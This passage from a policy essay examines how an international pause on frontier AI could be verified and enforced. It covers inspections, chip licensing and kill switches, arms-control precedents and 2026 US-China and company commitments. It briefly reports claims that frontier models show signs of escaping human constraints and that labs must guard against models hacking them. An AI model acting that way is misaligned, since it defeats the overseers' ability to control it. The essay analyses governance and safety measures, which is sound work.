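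Governments could exempt military data centers, but even a small exemption would undermine a strict pause. If it covered 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, those chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore assumes that a treaty may have to cover even very sensitive uses. It also advises governments to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would be easier for new data centers than for those that already mix civilian and secret work.

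### Sovereignty inside and outside the bargain

Some governments would object to foreign control even if inspectors learned no secrets. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that Chinese and American policy statements differ on what role the UN and similar bodies should have in AI governance.

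One answer is to leave regulation to each country, as Plan A does, and limit outsiders to checking the results. Under Daley's hypothetical agreement, national law would similarly require companies to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run technical staff would examine them. But governments would still have to admit foreign inspectors when the records looked suspicious. Writing its own law would do little to reassure a government that regards such visits as an insult or a threat.

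Countries that had no part in negotiating the pause have a different complaint, which is that they would have to accept inspections to enforce limits set by two stronger countries. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the coalition, but the chips come mainly from Taiwan, and companies run them in many other countries. Daley acknowledges that a real agreement would need the cooperation of any state that hosts chips, cloud services or parts of a distributed training run. If the pause froze AI at its current level, the United States and China would also keep the strongest models.

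The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unequal, but most countries joined it, partly because it promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could offer access to existing models, or computing services for countries that give up their own large clusters. A country could still refuse to join, as India, Israel and Pakistan did with the nuclear treaty, and the agreement would not bind it. Export controls could keep new chips from such a country but would not affect the chips it already had.

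### Surveillance and the concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the AI research group fast.ai, opposes surveillance of AI development altogether. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that strict licensing and surveillance would probably fail or backfire. He warned that they would concentrate power in the few organizations allowed to build strong models and could reverse social gains made since the Enlightenment. He preferred to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development open.

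Supporters of monitoring reply that its scope would be narrow, since even the strict MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 chips, more than almost any private individual owns. Many civil society groups have themselves asked for a pause on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

As algorithms improve, however, governments might have to widen monitoring to include machines with a single H100. They could promise at the start not to lower the threshold, but the pause would then become less effective each year.

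Monitoring would also affect people who own no AI chips. If monitors recomputed one in every 1,000 answers from a popular AI service, someone who receives ten answers a day would have a 97% chance of having at least one checked within a year. The checking computers could report only whether the outputs matched, so no person would need to read the conversation. But users would have to trust a facility containing a foreign government's equipment to delete what they had written. Checking one answer in 10,000 would reduce the chance to 31%, but an operator could then falsify ten times as many answers at the same risk of getting caught.

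The staff of AI companies would have even less privacy. Whole-Lab Inspection would let foreign inspectors read internal messages and work logs, and broader monitoring of research could affect tens of thousands of people. Limits on how long monitors keep data, enforced by audits, would reduce the danger of abuse. These protections depend partly on domestic courts and a free press, so monitoring could be most dangerous in countries without them. A government could also keep using the system against its own citizens after the pause ended.

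Power could become concentrated in companies as well as governments. A company with a leading model might welcome rules that stop newcomers from catching up. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan for slowing AI "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would shape regulation for its own benefit. A company may have that motive, but the rules wouldn't necessarily be bad for the public. A treaty could reduce established companies' advantage by requiring them to sell access to their models on equal terms, though someone would then have to police prices and service as well.

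### Proposals for an international agency

Many of these proposals need an organization that both sides trust. On September 21, 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI passes certain capability levels. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Neither the United States nor China was on the original list.

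Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a global body for "technology stability". Digital Journal (2026) reported in *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* that a candidate for UN secretary-general also called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons.

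In principle, an agency could solve the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe by inspecting everything and telling the other side only whether the country was complying. But a state must believe that the agency would report violations fairly and that rival spies could not infiltrate it. Iraq's experience is a warning about infiltration. AI inspectors that do not retain what they read might make espionage harder, but states would then have to trust whoever built and maintained them.

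Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that some American policy circles saw the launch of the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as a move in a contest over who governs AI. An agency that either country saw as belonging to the other could not be a neutral inspector. The United States and China could still inspect each other directly, as parties to bilateral arms treaties usually have.

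### What governments signed and what they only said

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI repeatedly in 2026, but the talks did not produce a signed commitment to verify limits on its development. The table groups the year's main statements by form.

| Date | Statement | Form | Bearing on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | The US and China will start an AI dialogue | Announced by China as a summit outcome | None specified |
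| September 21 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Written statement by 20 countries and the European Commission president | Asks UN members to explore an institution |
| September | The US and China will set up an AI safety channel | Announced after a summit | A channel for communication, not inspection |
| November 9 | Paris Declaration | Signed by nine governments and nine companies | Outside evaluation of models, with conditions |
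| November 19–20 | "Minimum guardrails", and humans in military AI decisions | Described by officials after a summit | No mechanism explained |

Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in Beijing in May, two years after the last official talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* pointed out that Washington had made no formal announcement to match China's. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticized the Chinese side too, for not publicly setting out clear goals.

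*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first session of these talks took place by late September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At the White House on September 24, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They still agreed on a safety channel and on calling the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's account, as summarized in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), referred to continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI. A shared concern about misuse by criminals or terrorists does not commit either country to limit its own models.

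Trump's language had changed by the next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China. In September, Xiao had advised against new technology restrictions immediately before talks, because they reduce the confidence the talks depend on.

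A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

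The Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call, contains more specific promises. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list. Developers promise to support evaluation by independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways consistent with existing practices. They also promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training. These would help a company obey a pause but wouldn't let anyone else check that it had. The text sets no deadlines and no limits on training. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth.

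Speeches and essays provide further evidence of Chinese interest. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's July call for "technological monitoring" to keep AI under human control. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These are unusually direct statements of concern. But "monitoring" could mean that Chinese agencies would watch Chinese companies, without China admitting American inspectors.

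### Whether technology or consent is the harder problem

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford, is fairly optimistic about the technology. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers can train models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. It then rates how well states could verify different kinds of agreement:

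| Agreement | If implemented in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

By this assessment, the reported understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions covers one of the hardest subjects to verify. It is closest to the last row, where the technology is weak and access is most sensitive. A pause on training would belong mainly in the row above, where the prospects are much better, but neither government has proposed one.

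The "yes" for data centers also depends on five years of serious effort, which governments would have to begin before they knew whether a treaty was coming. That answer is about feasibility, not whether states would sign. The report calls the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

Others consider willingness the harder problem. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, which is about nuclear weapons, argues that both sides must be open to a deal before it is useful to consider how to enforce one. Xiao calls the main obstacles to cooperation against AI misuse "less technical than political". The two countries can share the goal of preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists much more easily than the goal of pausing their own most valuable projects, so politics would probably be an even greater obstacle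 to a pause.

The two problems are linked, because better technology can make a state more willing to agree. Coe and Vaynman argue that spy satellites made the first superpower limits on nuclear missiles possible after similar talks had failed in 1964. But satellites could observe a country without its permission. The 1987 missile treaty is a closer parallel to AI, since it required inspectors on site. Narrower inspections helped, but so did a change in Moscow, where political leaders concluded that their military was exaggerating the danger. Without that change, better sensors would not have been enough. An analysis of past arms control in War on the Rocks points out that tense relations don't rule out such a change.

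Rival states could research verification technology together before they reach a political agreement. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification methods a suitable subject because rivals could study them with relatively little risk of helping each other build dangerous AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two governments start by sharing ways to test models for dangerous abilities.

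In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the nonprofit Safe AI Forum on November 24, 2026, Chinese and Western researchers discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They also discuss how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing with officials and industry. The paper is evidence that experts from both countries can discuss verification in detail, but it does not commit either government.

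The scientists who designed the nuclear test ban network worked together for two decades before the 1996 treaty adopted many of their ideas. Daley cites this work as proof that testing can come before political agreement, but thinks AI is moving too fast for that timetable. Daley suggests short rounds of tests, perhaps run separately in each country at first, to measure what a monitoring system detects, how quickly it detects it and which secrets it reveals.

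## What follows an alarm: treaty disputes and automatic shut-off

Even if both countries trusted the monitoring system, somebody would still have to decide whether a finding was true, whether it showed a violation and what to do about it. The accused government would have reasons to delay each of those decisions.

### From signal to response

Under the MIRI draft treaty, a technical body would collect evidence after an alarm, and an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would rule on it. The table shows the steps and the time limits that Scher and colleagues propose.

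| Step | Who decides | Time limit | What could delay or block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the signal | The technical body and each government's own analysts | None | Equipment faults, or intelligence that a government won't share |
| Ask for an explanation | Any member country | Acknowledgment in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | A plausible but false explanation |
| Inspect the site | The council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours of the decision | A veto by the accused, or a dispute over who the inspectors are |
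| Judge the evidence | The council | None | Disagreement between its members |
| Respond | The council, or any member country acting alone | None | Fear of retaliation, or of losing the treaty |

If the council ordered an inspection as soon as it heard the explanation, inspectors could enter the site about six days after the complaint. This is very fast by diplomatic standards. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, gives an accused state ten days just to answer the first question.

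The requirement for consensus is a much bigger obstacle than the deadlines. As long as the council has only two members, China and the United States could each veto any inspection on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it within 12 hours. That rule would suit an AI pause better, but it would need a council with more than two members.

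The draft has no such veto over the use of force. Any member with "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence could sabotage or bomb it, and the council would review the attack afterward. Attacks are supposed to be a last resort, but a government with such evidence could destroy a building even if it had been refused permission to inspect it.

The draft also allows no more than 20 of these inspections a year in each country. If the search for hidden sites produced ten false alarms a month that only a visit could resolve, inspectors would use the year's allowance in two months. Officials could watch the site for the 24 hours before each visit and search departing vehicles, so the owner would struggle to remove thousands of chips but could still delete a model's weights.

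### Two disputes that lasted more than six years

In July 1983, an American spy satellite detected a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because one deep inland could help guide interceptor missiles. The Krasnoyarsk radar was ten stories high and about 800 km from the nearest border. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that it had already been under construction for several years.

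According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States raised the matter that fall in the commission that handled treaty disputes. In January 1984 the Reagan administration called the radar a violation. Soviet officials replied that it was for tracking objects in space. But in an internal note of December 24, 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced the wrong way.

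The two sides then argued about what the Soviet Union should get for removing the radar. In July 1988, Moscow offered to take it down if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. American diplomats preparing for that year's review of the treaty had orders to seek the radar's removal but not to negotiate over it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. The United States had not yet decided how to respond. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that a Pentagon-led study of the options would not be ready until November, a week before the presidential election.

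The Soviet Union stopped construction in October 1988 and agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. On October 23, 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* adds that the leadership had known this for some time.

The second dispute concerned the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. American officials later said that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. By their account, Russia tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and at short range from a mobile launcher. Each test could appear legal on its own, but together they showed that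 Russia had a mobile missile with a banned range.

The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and made them public in July 2014. Russia denied the accusation, saying the missile's range was under 500 km. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left the treaty on August 2. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits. The American response ended the treaty without removing the missile. A pause on AI would have the same weakness if the main penalty for cheating were that the other side resumed development.

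Each dispute lasted about six years, several times longer than the 12-month response window at the start of Gan's model pause. A dispute over AI might not take as long. The United States could wait because an unfinished radar did little harm, while a government that feared a rival's AI would have more reason to hurry. But better instruments would not have saved much time in either case. The United States had pictures of the radar from the beginning, and the delay came from arguments over its purpose and what each side would give up. A government accused of secret training could likewise admit that a data center existed but claim that it was being used for something else.

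### Chips that need permission to run

One way around these delays is to build enforcement into the hardware, so that chips stop working unless somebody allows them to continue. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called a "Compute Pause Button", which combines controls on chips with a register of owners and limits on exports and production.

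The quickest of the proposed options is offline licensing. A regulator licenses each chip to perform a set number of FLOP, and the chip counts its own operations. When it reaches the limit, it shuts down or slows drastically until the owner installs a new license. The regulator signs each license with a secret cryptographic key, and the chip checks the signature before accepting the license. The owner can bring the license in on a memory stick, so the method also works in a data center with no outside connection.

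A chip with a remote kill switch keeps running until it receives an order to stop. The order takes effect at once, but a cheater can block it by disconnecting the chip from the network. A licensed chip that is disconnected can't receive a new license, so it stops when its current one expires. Licenses therefore work better against a hidden site, provided its chips have the licensing lock.

The same license covers both training and inference, however. An H100 running at half its rated speed performs about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in a month, so the regulator would have to license at least that much for a chip busy serving customers. Fewer than 800 chips with such licenses could together reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP within the month. So although licensing can stop chips after an alarm, it does little to keep each training run below a limit.

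Enforcing the limit itself would take more elaborate hardware. In one design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), a tamper-proof box contains the chip and a small supervising processor. The processor attaches to each result a receipt for the computation that went into it, and passes both to the next chip. Adding up the receipts gives the total computation used to produce a set of weights, and the box can halt a training run before it exceeds the limit.

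Al Ramiah and colleagues summarize how close each mechanism was to use in 2025:

| Mechanism | What it would do | Research still needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Stop a chip when its license runs out | Up to a year, as a firmware update | Owners may tamper with the firmware or forge licenses |
| Limits on connections | Keep chips from forming large clusters | Less than a year | Developers can train across separate clusters |
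| Model locking | Encrypt new weights so that only approved chips can run them | 1–5 years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |
| FLOP caps in flexHEGs | Halt training above a limit | Several years | Developers may split a run into smaller tasks |

Intel's "On Demand" service, the closest existing product cited, uses firmware to turn on extra features in processors that customers already own. It shows that a manufacturer can control a chip after selling it. But Intel's customers have much less to gain from attacking the lock than a government that wants to win an AI race and can take thousands of chips apart.

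Older chips are another gap. Firmware could add a lock to many of them, but Scher and colleagues point out that an owner hiding chips could choose not to install the update. In a MIRI post on covert projects, the author guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Even 10,000 could reach the draft's limit in a little over two days, and no regulator could switch them off. Automatic enforcement would work best on declared chips, which inspectors can also reach in person.

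### Acting without human judgment

If sensors triggered the shut-off directly, false alarms would trigger it too. At the false alarm rate that Kimpson measured, it would shut off every chip in a compliant data center two or three times a day.

Shutting off a large data center would harm many customers besides the suspected company. A hospital that used an AI model there to read scans would lose access at the same time as the suspected company, and so would a power company that used one to balance its grid. They could keep backups in other data centers, but a fault in the licensing system might stop those too, especially if all the licenses expired on the same day. Regulators could reduce that risk by staggering the expiry dates. They could also respond to a first alarm by cutting the fast connections between racks, which would obstruct training but let most inference continue.

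A thief with the licensing key could issue fake licenses to keep forbidden chips running, and a thief with the kill-switch key could shut down a country's AI services, perhaps at the start of a war. Requiring signatures from both the United States and China would make licenses harder to forge, but it would also let either country stop every chip by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, each country could license chips it was using to cheat. A group of five signatories that included both countries, any three of whom could renew a license, would avoid both problems if the two countries could agree on the other three members.

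Governments would also worry about how those legally authorized to shut off chips would use that power. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a regulator could refuse to renew a chip's license if the chip became subject to new export controls. China would probably regard that as an American trade weapon. A country that expected such treatment would run its army and hospitals on chips exempt from licensing, and it could then hide a secret project on those chips.

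Speed is a weak reason to accept these risks. If the response window is several months, a week of human review uses little of it. The delay would matter more if one short training run could produce a decisive model, but a false alarm would then be more dangerous too. A better argument for licenses is that chips without a renewed license would stop running even if governments were still in dispute, whereas the Krasnoyarsk radar stayed up while diplomats argued. People could still investigate each alarm and decide on each renewal, but the accused would have a reason to settle the dispute quickly.

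The accuser would have less reason to hurry, though, and could drag out a dispute to keep its rival's chips shut off. A treaty could limit this by renewing licenses automatically after, say, 30 days unless an independent panel has found a violation.

### Sanctions and force

Under the MIRI draft, the council could respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, making the violator give up chips or calling for sanctions. It could also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks and seizing chips to military strikes. Except in emergencies, trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first. The draft doesn't depend on automatic shut-off. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches and licenses that several countries must approve, but only as options for governments worried about members leaving.

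A country that used force would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop attacking. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression or to retaliate. A country under attack probably would not keep that promise, especially if it thought the evidence was wrong.

The precedents for enforcement are mixed. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) cites the UN sanctions on North Korea, which many countries have broken, and the cyberattack and airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Two months after the June 2025 strikes, he said he did not yet know how effective they had been. Scher and colleagues add the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these attacks are weak evidence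 of what would happen if the United States bombed a Chinese data center or China bombed an American one.

MIRI replies that the danger would make the threats believable. In its post on covert projects, it argues that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would destroy a rival's AI infrastructure even if the rival saw this as grounds for war. On this view, the rival only has to believe that the other side is frightened enough to act, whether or not it shares the fear.

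A threat to attack data centers that break the treaty may be hard to make credible in advance. A country that cheats probably thinks it can control superintelligence, and it may suspect that its accuser privately thinks the same and wants to win the race. It might then dismiss the threat as a bluff. If it did believe the threat, it might move its chips underground, hurry to finish its system or prepare to strike first. Attacking on mistaken evidence would be the worst outcome, since it could start a war between nuclear powers over a data center that had followed the rules.

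In Gan's main example, the threat to resume development is enough to deter cheating. MIRI can't rely on that threat, because it expects superintelligence to be fatal whoever builds it. Its draft therefore has to prevent a violation from succeeding, by force if nothing else works.

The same reasoning explains the draft's rules on withdrawal. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. A government that left in order to race would have strong reason to ignore them, as North Korea ignored objections when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In practice, then, the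 rules would depend on the same threat of force.

### States that never join

A country outside the treaty could build superintelligence itself. A post by MIRI on such countries also lists subtler problems. Members could secretly move research there, researchers could emigrate, and companies free of the treaty's costs could undercut those that complied. Members would also have to pay to monitor every country that stayed out.

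MIRI mainly proposes denying these countries chips. A member coalition that included the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would control nearly all of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies dominate the market for the fast memory those chips need. Chips that outsiders already owned would gradually wear out, but algorithms could improve fast enough to more than offset the loss.

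Members would also ban their citizens and companies from helping with forbidden research anywhere. MIRI proposes giving countries that join access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with the cost of monitoring. Countries that refused to join would face trade restrictions. If they seemed to be approaching superintelligence, they would also face the same escalation to sabotage and force as a member that cheated.

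That last step raises a legal problem, because a country that never signed has not agreed to any limit. The draft argues that the right of self-defense in the UN Charter covers attacks made before a superintelligence exists. Many governments reject such a broad reading, and a country that did not believe in the danger would see the attack as unprovoked. Authorization by the Security Council would give the action more legitimacy, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it.

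The same post treats partial membership as workable. That seems plausible if the few countries that make or own most of the world's chips all join. If one of them stays out, the coalition would have to tolerate its AI project or risk a war to stop it, as with a powerful cheater.

### The White House agreement

The commitments AI companies made in 2026 include almost none of these mechanisms. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page safety agreement at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior and give staff enough authority to prevent hacking by the models. Outside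 evaluators would assess each company, and an independent committee of its board would review reports on its controls.

President Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement doesn't limit training, so a company could comply fully and still build a more capable model. It also states no consequences for a breach, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". An evaluator who found a serious problem could alert the company's board, but the agreement names no outside authority to judge the matter or order a response.

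Voluntary rules can still have some effect. A company that ignored its auditors would risk bad publicity and might weaken its defense in a lawsuit. David Sacks argues that existing law would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage is done. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both called the agreement a start, and its text leaves room for future laws. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Their findings would then go to a body with the power to act on them, though only for American companies.
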